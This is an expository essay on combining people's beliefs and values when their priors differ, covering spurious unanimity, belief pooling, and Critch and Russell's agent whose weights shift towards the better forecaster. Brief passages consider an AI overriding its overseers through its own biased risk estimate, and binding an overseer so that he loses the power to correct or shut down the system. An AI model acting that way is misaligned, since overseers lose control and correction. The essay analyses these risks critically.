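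The theorem also holds approximately when its assumptions are slightly violated. Nascimento (2026) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if the option everyone prefers is never worse than the alternative by more than ε on the group's own scale, the group's utility stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum.

### Why the theorem fails when probabilities differ

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that Harsanyi's result does not carry over to people who assign different probabilities to events, and Philippe Mongin proved a version for Savage's theory in 1995. Mongin's later paper, *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a shorter proof that needs only a little algebra.

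The Pareto condition still makes the group's score for every act a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's expected utilities. Take an act that yields outcome x in state s, and in every other state yields an outcome that we can set at zero for everyone. If the group has a probability p₀ and a utility u₀ of its own, then:

p₀(s) × u₀(x) = a × p_Ana(s) × u_Ana(x) + b × p_Ben(s) × u_Ben(x)

For an outcome that is certain, the probabilities drop out:

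u₀(x) = a × u_Ana(x) + b × u_Ben(x)

Putting the second equation into the first gives:

a × [p₀(s) − p_Ana(s)] × u_Ana(x) + b × [p₀(s) − p_Ben(s)] × u_Ben(x) = 0

This must hold for every outcome, including one that matters only to Ana. For that outcome the second term is zero, so the group must either use Ana's probability or give her no weight. Likewise, if an outcome matters only to Ben, the group must use his probability or give him no weight. The group can't use both probabilities, so it has to ignore one person and adopt the other's beliefs and values.

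The Pareto condition makes the group use Ana's probability of 5% on matters that affect only her and Ben's 20% on matters that affect only him, but a single rational agent has only one probability for each event.

A slightly stronger Pareto condition also requires the group to side with anyone who has a preference when nobody else objects. Both weights must then be positive, and no ranking satisfies all the requirements. For two people, these results require only that their probabilities differ and their utilities are neither essentially the same nor exactly opposed. For larger groups, the results require stronger assumptions about how varied the members are, and without them some acceptable compromises exist.

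### The duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example in which two gentlemen are considering a duel and either can back down.

| | First man wins | No duel | Second man wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's utility | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Second man's utility | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | −4 | 0 | −4 |

Two men are considering a duel in which the winner gets a utility of 1 and the loser gets −5, compared with 0 for each if they don't fight. A man who gives himself a probability p of winning expects p − 5(1 − p) from the duel, which is positive if p is above 5/6. If each is 90% sure he will win, each expects +0.4 and wants to fight. The Pareto condition then requires the group to prefer the duel, although the men's utilities will sum to −4 whoever wins.

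Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. The men disagree about who will win and about who should win, and the two disagreements cancel out, so both agree to the duel. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that this agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, not that the duel should be forbidden.

The people involved need not be enemies. Suppose Ana puts an action's chance of failure at 5% and L at 100, as before, while Ben now puts the chance at 40% and L at only 10. The action is worth +4.5 to her and 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2 to him, so both approve. Ana approves because she thinks a failure is unlikely, and Ben because he would hardly mind one. Someone with Ben's belief and Ana's values would value the action at −34.

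Agreement for opposite reasons is common in theory. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) shows that, in Savage's framework, if two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many pairs of acts on which they agree for opposite reasons.

### Whether to honour agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin argues that an observer who ranks options for a group needs reasons for the ranking. People's preferences are not enough, since they may express mere tastes or overlook important consequences, so the observer has to rely on people's reasons for them. If people share a preference but their reasons conflict, the observer has no basis for adopting either that preference or its opposite.

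Mongin gives the example of a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer, fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life, and they welcome that. The rest expect it to bring a little convenience and leave their way of life intact, which is what they want. Everyone supports the bridge, but whatever happens, one group will be disappointed. Mongin thinks an international organisation should not base its case for funding the bridge on this agreement.

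The natural defence of the Pareto condition is that it respects people's own judgment. If everyone affected wants the bridge, an outsider who withholds it because their reasons differ seems to claim an authority that nobody granted. Mongin replies that this defence concerns decisions rather than preferences. Citizens voting strategically may unanimously elect a president whom some of them like less than a rival. The result is legitimate because they chose it, even though they did not all prefer it. Mongin accepts that spurious agreement is probably a problem for democracy too, but not one serious enough to call popular sovereignty into question.

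Despite this reply, much of the defence still holds when an AI takes instructions. If Ana and Ben have heard each other's reasons and still tell the AI to go ahead, they have made a decision, and the AI should normally comply if they alone bear the consequences. But if the AI has only predicted from their past ratings that both would approve, they haven't made that decision, and Mongin's objection applies in full.

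Mongin also argues that people are sovereign only over their values. Evidence can show that a factual judgment is wrong, so the observer should examine it even if everyone shares it. But Mongin concedes that values often contain factual judgments. For example, people think a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of what they have learned about it from science. Ben's L raised the same problem, because it could be read as an estimate of how wrong a failure would be.

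Mongin thinks agreement can be spurious even when there is no uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and another wants only the second, but both support the bridge because each thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes. An AI could therefore record everyone's probabilities and overall utilities correctly and still miss a conflict over what makes an outcome good.

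### Keeping the Pareto condition and giving up group beliefs

Adding up people's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities, respects every unanimous preference. However, the total does not correspond to one set of beliefs and one fixed set of values.

Suppose Ana and Ben have equal weights, but Ana puts the chance of failure at 5% and Ben puts it at 20%. One unit of utility after a failure then adds 0.05 to the group's total if it goes to Ana and 0.20 if it goes to Ben. Ben's utility therefore counts four times as much as Ana's if the action fails, and slightly less than hers if it works. An AI that acted this way over time would in effect be settling a bet between them.

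Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears if the group's utilities can depend on the state in this way. But the group then no longer has definite beliefs, because the rescaling argument applies to it as it did to Ben. When Mongin restores definite probabilities, using a method related to Karni and Schmeidler's hypothetical choices, much of the impossibility returns, but only within particular sets of states. For example, in states where people's tastes differ enough, the group must again take its relative probabilities from one person.

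The duel also passes under this approach, because the two men's expected utilities add up to +0.8. The approach is better suited to dividing control between people than to estimating what is likely to happen. An AI using it could not tell Ana and Ben what chance of failure it was assuming on their behalf.

### Averaging beliefs and values separately

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the group rational and weaken the Pareto condition instead. Their version applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too.

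By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. More surprisingly, its probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs. Suppose Ana and Ben both give some event a probability of 1/2. Each is then indifferent between a bet that gives x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and the same bet with x and y swapped. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 1/2. Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to every event.

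With equal weights, this rule gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning and either victory an average utility of −2, so the group prefers no duel. For Ana and Ben's action, the average chance of failure is 22.5% and the average L is 55. The group's expected utility is 0.775 × 10 − 0.225 × 55 = −4.6, so it rejects the action even though both of them want it. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a panel of experts in the same position and thought the averages gave the right answer.

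But that verdict depends on how the AI compares Ana's and Ben's utilities. The calculation treats a loss of 100 to her as ten times as bad as a loss of 10 to him. Brandl's scaling instead gives each person's worst outcome a 0 and best outcome a 1. Doing nothing then has a utility of 0.91 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, an average of 0.70. The action has an expected utility of 0.775, so the group now approves it. Brandl's theorem is about groups of three or more, but the calculation is the same for two. More information about the risk would not settle which scale is fairer.

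The restricted condition also does not determine the weights. One person could have all the weight, so further conditions are needed to ensure that everyone counts.

### Requiring one belief that would justify everyone

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a different fix that doesn't use averages. It keeps a unanimous preference only if there is some single belief that would lead everyone to that preference if they all held it. People don't have to actually hold that belief.

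Suppose Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the probability is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3, so both want to bet. No single belief could make the bet attractive to both, because one's expected gain would be the other's expected loss, so the bet fails the test. The duel fails too, because the two men can't both have more than a 5/6 chance of winning.

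An investment in a start-up passes this test. Agnes thinks her company has a 90% chance of making $10 million but won't risk $1 million of her own money on it. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is indifferent to risk and will put up the million for half the profit. Any probability above 1/6 would justify the investment for him, and Agnes would gain at any of those probabilities too, so the deal does not depend on their different beliefs.

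By this standard, Ana and Ben's agreement is also acceptable. If both put the chance of failure at 5%, the action would be worth +4.5 to her and +9 to him, and both would favor it at any chance below 9.1%. Averaging beliefs and values led the group to refuse the same action. The no-betting test is more permissive because it requires only that some shared belief would lead both to favor the action, however far that belief is from Ben's.

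Gilboa and colleagues point out that once we know everyone wants the deal, the test requires their utilities but not their actual beliefs. They have in mind a regulator who can see what two pension funds are trading but not what their managers expect. The test's weakness is that the reconciling belief can be far-fetched. Suppose Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and could invest them in a joint project.

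| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail receives | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Bart receives | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want to invest. If all three states were equally likely, each would expect 7/3, which is more than 2, so the project passes. But neither thinks state 3 is possible. Almost any bet would pass if we added an imaginary state in which everyone enjoys eternal bliss.

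Other economists allow only beliefs that lie between the ones people actually hold. Gilboa and colleagues reply that if people's beliefs conflict, at least one person is wrong, and everyone may be. That is fair, but an AI that chose the list of possible states itself could use the freedom to go outside that range to approve nearly anything. The test also gives an AI no guidance when people want different things, such as when Ana approves and Ben refuses.

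### When agreement hides private information

So far, people's probabilities have differed because their priors differ. If people have different information, even complete agreement about a probability can mislead. In an example from Mongin, with numbers added, one in ten balls in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer wants to know whether they drew an even number of white balls, counting zero as even.

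Someone who draws a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, and so will put the probability of an even number at 10%. Someone who draws a black ball will say 90%. If both people say 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white balls. The number is then two, which is certainly even, but averaging their answers gives 10%.

Mongin and Pivato (2019) call this problem complementary ignorance in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*. The restricted Pareto condition does not avoid it, because the two people agree on the probability, so the condition applies. If the two had heard each other's answers, each would have worked out what the other saw, as in the exchanges that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied. An AI should therefore let people share their evidence before it combines their probabilities.

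Mongin and Pivato's preferred solution separates uncertainties on which people agree, such as a fair coin toss, from those on which they disagree. On the disputed questions, the group has its own probabilities, which need not be related to its members'. This avoids both spurious unanimity and complementary ignorance, but it leaves open where the group's probabilities should come from. For an AI, the obvious source is its own assessment of the evidence, including what it can infer from people's opinions. That is attractive if the AI forecasts better than Ana and Ben. But it also gives the AI a great deal of power, because a biased estimate of the risk could lead it to override them while appearing to respect their values.

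### Multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them

Averaging has another defect when new evidence arrives. Suppose Ana and Ben start at 5% and 20% and then both see the earlier test's alarm go off. An AI could combine their beliefs first and then update the result, or let them update first and then combine. The order should not affect the answer, but it does when the AI combines beliefs by averaging.

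| | Before the alarm | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 12.5% | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| Multiplying | 10.3% | 35.3% | 35.3% |

Multiplying here means geometric pooling. For each state, the AI raises each person's probability to a power equal to that person's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two people with equal weights, it takes the square root of the product before rescaling. Bayes' rule also works by multiplying and rescaling, so the AI can pool the probabilities before or after updating on evidence.

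Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that the difference can change a decision. In his version of the duel, the second man does not mind dying, and both men think he may have a better weapon. They then learn that he doesn't. If the group averages the men's beliefs before updating on this news, the duel has an expected utility of +0.08 and the group favours it. If the group averages their beliefs after they update, the expected utility is −0.19 and the group opposes it. If the group multiplies their beliefs instead of averaging them, the expected utility is +0.01 in either order.

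A group that changes its plans in this way can lose money for certain to someone who bets against it before and after the news. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) use a similar argument in *Groupthink* to conclude that a group's probabilities should follow Bayes' rule. Dietrich goes further and proves that, given three or more states, the only rules that make a group fully rational combine a weighted sum of members' utilities with a weighted geometric average of their probabilities. The proof assumes that the group's preferences vary continuously with its members', and that the group respects unanimous preferences at least when everyone has the same beliefs.

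Multiplication can also combine private information correctly. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of failure at 5%, each runs a separate test, and both alarms sound. Each now says 20%, but someone who knew about both alarms would say 54%. Averaging gives 20%, and so does multiplying if they report only the chance of failure. If they instead report a probability for every combination of failure and the two test results, Ana gives zero to every combination in which her test was silent, and Ben does the same for his. Multiplying then leaves only the combinations in which both alarms sounded, and these give 54%. But reports this detailed would reveal what Ana and Ben saw.

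That power to eliminate is dangerous when a zero comes from overconfidence, because one person who rules out a disaster makes the group rule it out, whatever the others think. Multiplying can also change a probability that everyone agrees on. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the total chance of failure at 10%. Ana thinks there is a 9% chance of a software fault and a 1% chance of an operator's mistake, and Ben thinks the reverse. Multiplying gives each cause about 3.1%, so the group's total is 6.25% instead of the 10% they agreed on.

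There is a stronger case for multiplying people's probabilities when they will keep learning from the same evidence, but averaging is safer when one of them may have wrongly dismissed a possibility.

### When people hold ranges of probabilities

Few people have a belief as exact as 5%. Ana might consider anything from 2% to 12% plausible, and Ben anything from 8% to 30%. Because these ranges overlap, one might hope that the Pareto condition could be satisfied.

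In one model, each person has a range of probabilities and judges one option at least as good as another only if that holds at every probability in the range. Otherwise, the person makes no judgment. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed in 2016 that a group can then satisfy the Pareto condition and give everyone some weight, provided that at least one probability lies in everyone's range. The group's range must lie within the overlap of the individual ranges, which for Ana and Ben is 8% to 12%.

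This solution depends on treating every probability in a range as equally plausible. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows people to find some probabilities more plausible than others. Under the Pareto condition, the group must then ignore somebody unless everyone shares a most plausible probability. If Ana's most plausible figure is 5% and Ben's is 6%, the group has to ignore one of them, even if their ranges are otherwise almost identical.

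Even identical probability ranges may not be enough. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) adds the condition that if nobody judges one option at least as good as another, the group must not either. This is meant to respect people who withhold judgment. In the paper's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. The status quo is worth 0 to both. In one state the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other state these numbers are reversed. Both think the probability of the first state could be anything from 20% to 80%.

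At a probability of 80%, the reform is worth +10 to Ann, so she can't say that the status quo is at least as good. At 20%, it is worth +10 to Bob, so he can't either. The new condition therefore forbids the group from saying it. But the average utility of the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that gives Ann and Bob equal weight should clearly prefer the status quo. This is spurious unanimity again, because Ann and Bob withhold judgment by relying on opposite ends of the same probability range.

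Kurata and Nakamura prove that when people hold ranges of plausible probabilities, the new condition usually lets only one person's values count. Their remedy is to apply the condition only to options on which people's tastes agree. For every combination of the members' plausible probabilities, the group's range must then include some weighted average of them, so the group can't discard inconvenient opinions. An AI using this remedy would have to know whose tastes agree before deciding where the condition applies.

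### What an AI would do under each rule

The table applies the rules to two cases, with all weights equal. In the first, both overseers approve, but for different reasons. Ana puts the chance of failure at 5% and L at 100, while Ben puts the chance of failure at 40% and L at 10. In the second, both put L at 100, but Ben refuses because he puts the chance of failure at 20%.

| Rule | Both approve | Ben refuses |
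|---|---|---|
| Plain Pareto condition | Go ahead | No answer |
| No-betting Pareto | Go ahead | No answer |
| Average beliefs and values | Refuse (−4.6) | Refuse (−3.8) |
| The same, with utilities rescaled from 0 to 1 | Go ahead | Refuse |
| Multiply beliefs, average values | Refuse (−0.3) | Refuse (−1.3) |
| Use the AI's own estimate, average values | Go ahead if below 15.4% | Go ahead if below 9.1% |

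The two Pareto conditions give no result in the second column because they apply only when people agree. An AI that has to act anyway needs one of the other rules, and someone has to choose that rule's weights and scale, which no theorem determines. In the first column, this choice matters as much as whether the AI averages or multiplies.

Only the plain Pareto condition can work from approvals alone. Every other rule needs at least people's utilities, and most need their probabilities too. The AI can't infer utilities or probabilities from people's choices without further assumptions, so it has to ask about each separately. If it recorded only that Ana and Ben both approved, it would treat them like two people who both put the risk at 5% and L at 100.

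## An AI agent that serves people with different priors

An AI agent that works for Ana and Ben for a year will make many decisions, and what it observes will fit one of their priors better than the other. Before it starts, they could agree that it will favour whoever turns out to have predicted better. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that an agent generally has to work this way, or it will miss agreements that both people would find attractive. The better forecaster therefore gains influence over the agent's goals as well as its beliefs.

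### A bet over a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Neither cares about the colour. They have to instruct the robot before anyone sees the cake.

| Instruction | Alice expects | Bob expects |
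|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Give it all to whoever was right about the colour | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

Both prefer the second instruction, which is in effect a bet. A robot that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights can't carry it out. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Alice if she has more than two thirds of the weight, gives it all to Bob if she has less than one third, and splits it if her weight is in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one person would still expect less than 27.

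The robot can carry out the bet by multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the colour it sees. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.5 × 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 for Bob, or 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to sum to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

This rule produces a bet only when both people want one. If half a cake were worth 28 to each of them, the robot would split a red cake despite the 9 to 1 weights, because 28 is more than 27. Alice and Bob would also have preferred the split beforehand.

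### The theorem

A policy tells the agent what to do after every possible series of observations. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, where each person judges the policies by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights for which the agent always chooses the action that maximises:

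w_Alice × P_Alice(observations so far) × E_Alice(utility to Alice) + w_Bob × P_Bob(observations so far) × E_Bob(utility to Bob)

P_Alice(observations so far) is Alice's prior probability of everything the agent has seen, given the actions it took. E_Alice is the utility she would expect from the action after updating her own beliefs on those observations. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the two P terms are always equal, so the weights never shift and the rule reduces to the fixed weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem.

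The proof first lets the agent choose between policies at random before it starts. The pairs of expected utilities it can offer Alice and Bob then form a convex shape, meaning the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. Every point on the outer edge of the shape maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities, so a Pareto-optimal policy maximises w_Alice × E_Alice + w_Bob × E_Bob for some weights w_Alice and w_Bob.

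The same weighted sum is the expected utility in an imaginary problem. In this problem, a hidden coin, biased according to those weights, decides whether Alice or Bob is right about how the world works, and only that person's utility counts. An agent solving it would use each observation to update its probabilities for how the coin landed by Bayes' rule, and these probabilities are the shifting weights.

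The coin makes facts about the world look like evidence about whose values are correct. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls the coin a fiction that links "is" and "ought". The cake's colour shows that Alice predicted it better, but it gives no reason to think she deserves more cake.

### Beliefs and tastes give the same policy

The earlier rescaling argument applies to the cake too. Suppose Alice and Bob both give red a probability of 50%, but a whole red cake is worth 54 to Alice and 6 to Bob, and a whole green cake is worth 6 to Alice and 54 to Bob. Half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one, as before. Each still expects 27 from the bet and 20 from the split.

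On this description, Alice loves red cake, Bob loves green cake, and the robot gives each cake to the person who will enjoy it, so there is no bet. Critch and Russell's rule leads to the same policy on both descriptions, because it uses each person's probabilities and utilities only in combination. An agent that knew all of Alice's and Bob's preferences between policies could follow the rule without knowing whether they differed in priors or values.

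An agent that averages people's beliefs and adds up their utilities acts differently depending on whether Alice and Bob differ in their priors or in their tastes. If they differ in their priors, it always splits the cake, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it. If they differ in their tastes, it gives Alice the red cake, which is worth 54 to her, more than the 36 + 4 = 40 from a split. Averaging also gives more weight to the beliefs of whoever predicted better. After a red cake, Alice's beliefs count nine times as much as Bob's in any later forecast, but their utilities still count equally.

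The bet also fails the no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues. Alice would prefer the bet to a split only if she gave red a probability above 2/3, and Bob only if he gave green a probability above 2/3, so no single belief could lead both to prefer it.

An AI designer therefore has to choose between respecting people's own priors and refusing to let them bet. The bet gives both people what they asked for, and a robot that splits the cake anyway overrules them about their own cake. But whatever the colour turns out to be, the split produces more total utility than the bet, which leaves one person with nothing.

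In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said that his result was not a normative claim that agents ought to settle bets, and that the dynamics it describes could lead to many bad outcomes. He wanted to make cooperation more attractive, because two countries that can't agree on how a shared AI system should behave may build rival systems in a hurry and neglect safety. If each side expects to benefit from an agreement, it is more likely to prefer it to what it could get alone. That is a good reason to offer people such an agreement, but a much weaker reason to impose it on people who never negotiated.

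### How much the loser can lose

Once Alice and Bob have both seen the red cake, they no longer disagree about its colour. Only their competing interests remain, and the robot now resolves them with weights of 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Bob does not regain his influence by correcting his belief.

The effect grows as the agent makes more observations. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and each is certain of a fixed failure rate for the agent's actions, 5% for Ana and 20% for Ben. The agent takes 20 actions and all of them work. Ana gave this run a probability of about 36% and Ben about 1.2%, so her weight is now 31 times his. Suppose Ben also wants the agent to keep customers' records private, and Ana doesn't care. The agent would now accept a loss of 30 to Ben for a gain of 1 to Ana. Because Ben was wrong about how often actions fail, he has also lost nearly all his influence over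 privacy.

An agent that averaged their beliefs would also come to share Ana's view of the risk and put the chance of failure at about 5.5%. But it would still give Ben's concern for privacy half the weight.

The rule does the most harm to people who give no chance to the other person being right, and most of the damage to Ben comes from that certainty. If he had given a 50% chance to Ana's figure and a 50% chance to his own, he would have considered any series of outcomes at least half as likely as Ana did. The ratio could then never have gone above 2 to 1, however long the agent worked.

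The person who gains influence may not understand the world better in any important way, because the weights depend only on how well people predict what the agent observes. In the earlier audit example, Ana expected a sound AI system to pass 80% of the audits and Ben expected 75%. If the pass rate settled at 80%, the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's would approach about 1,650 to 1. Ana would gain almost complete control because her prediction was five percentage points closer, whether or not she was right that the audits were informative.

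### Whether the bet is fair

Someone who loses a bet normally has no grounds for complaint. Alice and Bob both consented to this one, and each expected to gain from it. The bet also treated them symmetrically, since each stood to lose if the other was right.

But people do not choose their priors. Suppose someone knew they had an equal chance of getting Alice's prior or Bob's, regardless of the cake's colour. They would have a 50% chance of being right, so the bet would be worth 15 to them and the split 20, and they would choose the split. Alice and Bob prefer the bet only because each is confident in a prior that may have come from an accident of birth or upbringing.

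Hanson's argument about the origins of priors strengthens this objection. If Alice and Bob accepted the argument, they would agree on the colour and no longer want to bet. They can reject it without being irrational, but an agent should still ask people where their confidence comes from before it stakes their future influence on that confidence.

A bet over one cake is easy to defend because Alice and Bob know what they can lose. It is much harder to defend a bet that stakes all of Ben's values, particularly if he didn't realise that a forecast about failures could affect how much his privacy counted. If other people rely on Ben to represent them, they also lose influence because of a prior they may not share.

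According to *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023), the legal duty of impartiality forbids trustees and company directors to let self-interest or favouritism influence how they balance people's interests, but does not require them to give everyone equal weight. An AI agent that shifted weights by a formula might pass that test. But the usual way to deal with a conflict between principals is to get everyone's consent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that informed consent would be highly impractical for a popular AI system with thousands or millions of principals, so a system on that scale lacks the main justification for the bet.

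### Whether the loser will keep to the deal

Once Bob sees that the cake is red, he gets nothing if he keeps to the deal but might get half if he breaks it. Critch and Russell acknowledge that making such bets explicit will help negotiations only if people are still willing to honour them after losing.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and looked at how the deal would appear to the loser. The agent moves around a grid with two goals. The first person wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes a fifth of moves fail.

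In a world where every move succeeds, the agent sets off towards goal 2. Each success multiplies the odds in the first person's favour by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes the odds have grown about sixfold, and the agent turns towards goal 1. In a world where moves can fail, the first move happens to fail. The first person considered failure impossible, so their weight falls to zero, and no later observation can raise it.

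Desai and colleagues then used simulations to estimate what the losing person would expect at each step. The second person's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned round, and then fell sharply. The first person's collapsed after a single move. Desai and colleagues recognise that the losing person may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment had no human participants, so it shows when the temptation would arise but not how often people would give in to it.

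One solution is to limit the stakes. Suppose Alice and Bob expect a long run of cakes, all of the same colour, and either can leave the arrangement for an alternative worth 10 per cake. The robot could split every second cake and give the others to whoever was right. The winner would average 25 per cake and the loser 10, so the loser would gain nothing by leaving. Beforehand, each would expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than the 27 from the full bet but more than the 20 from always splitting.

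This compromise is inefficient by Critch and Russell's standard, because both people would have preferred the full bet when they signed. They may accept it anyway. In a review published by NeurIPS (2018), a referee of the paper doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often seem to choose a fairer arrangement over a more efficient one.

Commitment is a more serious problem when the people oversee an AI system, because overseers can normally correct the system or shut it down. Holding Ben to the deal would mean taking that power away from him just when he most wants to use it. But his power to stop the agent also protects Ana if the agent has a fault that neither of them predicted. It would be safer to exclude that power from any bet, even if both of them were willing to include it.

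### When the disagreement has really settled

Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they create the agent. Each has already taken the other's disagreement into account and does not want to revise their beliefs further. Without this assumption, the agent could turn a difference in information into a bet that one of them should not have accepted.

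Suppose Ben's 20% comes from the alarm that Ana hasn't heard. If the agent treats 5% and 20% as their settled priors, it will promise Ben more influence if actions fail and Ana more if they succeed. Ana would refuse these terms if she knew about the alarm. Critch suggests that people might trade information before they set the weights, so Ana could give up some influence in return for what Ben knows. But an agent that serves them both and already knows about the alarm should tell her.

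Real people are probably far from having common knowledge. Aumann's agreement theorem also assumes it, and Critch told Filan that on a scale where the theorem requires a 1, people in practice might reach 0.3. Two people can argue about whether AI systems should respect privacy, reduce the dispute to a prediction about whether people will be distressed, and still not notice that they mean different things by "distressed". In Critch's experience, when a disagreement seems to have settled, more talking nearly always reveals some confusion or missing information.

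The agent cannot rely on unlimited discussion either. Two people who share a prior can come within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, using a number of messages that grows no faster than 1/(δ × ε²), however many possible states there are. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites this result but calls the common prior a very strong assumption for people and AI systems, and develops a theory of how to reach agreement without it. Critch and Russell's theory instead covers what to do when people have failed to agree.

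The theorem also assumes that people are ideal Bayesians with fixed priors. Critch points out that people change their beliefs by thinking, without new evidence. Ben might reflect for an evening and decide that his 20% had never been reasonable. The agent would still hold him to it, because the deal depends on what he believed at the start.

Finally, the agent needs to know what people really believe, and someone who understands the formula may have reasons to misreport their beliefs. Another NeurIPS referee thought the formula discourages lying, because a person whose stated beliefs predict badly loses influence. This gives people a reason to report beliefs that fit the evidence, but they can also exaggerate how much the agent's decisions will affect them, and no observation would expose that.

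### What current agents can represent

Recent research on AI agents with several users mostly leaves out differences in priors. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes each user by a utility function, a level of authority and a private context, which contains what that user knows and wants. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about whose instructions come first and who may see which information. Ana and Ben could differ in their information or their values in this model, but it does not represent their priors separately. If they had seen the same evidence and still said 5% and 20%, the model would have to treat their disagreement as a difference in utility. The weights are also set from outside, so they do not change when one user predicts better than another.

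Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on cases with a correct answer. For example, when a chief executive orders a halt to a project and an engineer asks to continue it, the agent should follow the chief executive. Conflict between users still made most models less accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly carried out 94.2% of instructions when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. In another test, the best model arranged a valid meeting time in only 80.1% of cases. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) test whether an agent stays loyal to one person while it negotiates with somebody else, so their agents don't have to balance two people's beliefs.

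Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that an AI should aim to maximise any combination of preferences. They argue that comparing one person's utility with another's requires a moral justification that utility theory can't supply, and they think no developer has the incentive to build an AI that serves everyone impartially. For each kind of system, they would have people negotiate standards that the developer could justify to everyone affected. If people can't agree, each could use a separate system, provided it has little effect on others.

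Most of this critique concerns values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention in a footnote that Harsanyi's theorem needs shared beliefs, but they do not discuss what to do when people's priors differ. Their approach still suggests an answer to Ben's problem. He could reasonably reject a standard that takes away his say over privacy because he forecast failures badly. Ana and Ben could agree that the agent will learn from whoever predicts better without changing the weight it gives each person's values.

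Negotiated standards would still involve some bets. Suppose Ben asks for a rule that gives him full control of the agent for a month after any failure. Ana will ask for little in return because she thinks a failure is unlikely, and Ben will value the rule highly because he thinks a failure is likely. By agreeing to it, they implicitly bet on whether the agent will fail. Critch and Russell expect such bets in any contract between people with different beliefs. An AI that helps to draft the rule could at least tell Ana and Ben what they are betting on and how much each could lose.

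## How an AI can mediate a dispute whose source is unclear

Before Ana and Ben can negotiate terms like these, they need to know what they disagree about. Suppose Ana has approved an action, Ben has refused it, and neither has said why. An AI that serves both can still get them to share their evidence, ask each of them about the risk and the loss separately, and ask what would change their minds. It can then look for an action that both would accept whatever the cause of the dispute. If there isn't one, it can gather more evidence or wait.

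### Sharing the evidence

The AI first shares the evidence with everyone so that it can see what disagreement remains. If only Ben has heard the alarm, telling Ana about it ends the dispute.

People often fail to share what they know. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Everyone saw some of the facts, but other facts were shown to only one member, and each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate. The members shared a goal, because they would earn a bonus if all three chose the right candidate. Without help, 32.6% of groups succeeded. With an AI that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early favourites, 56.5% did, although the AI did not know the right answer.

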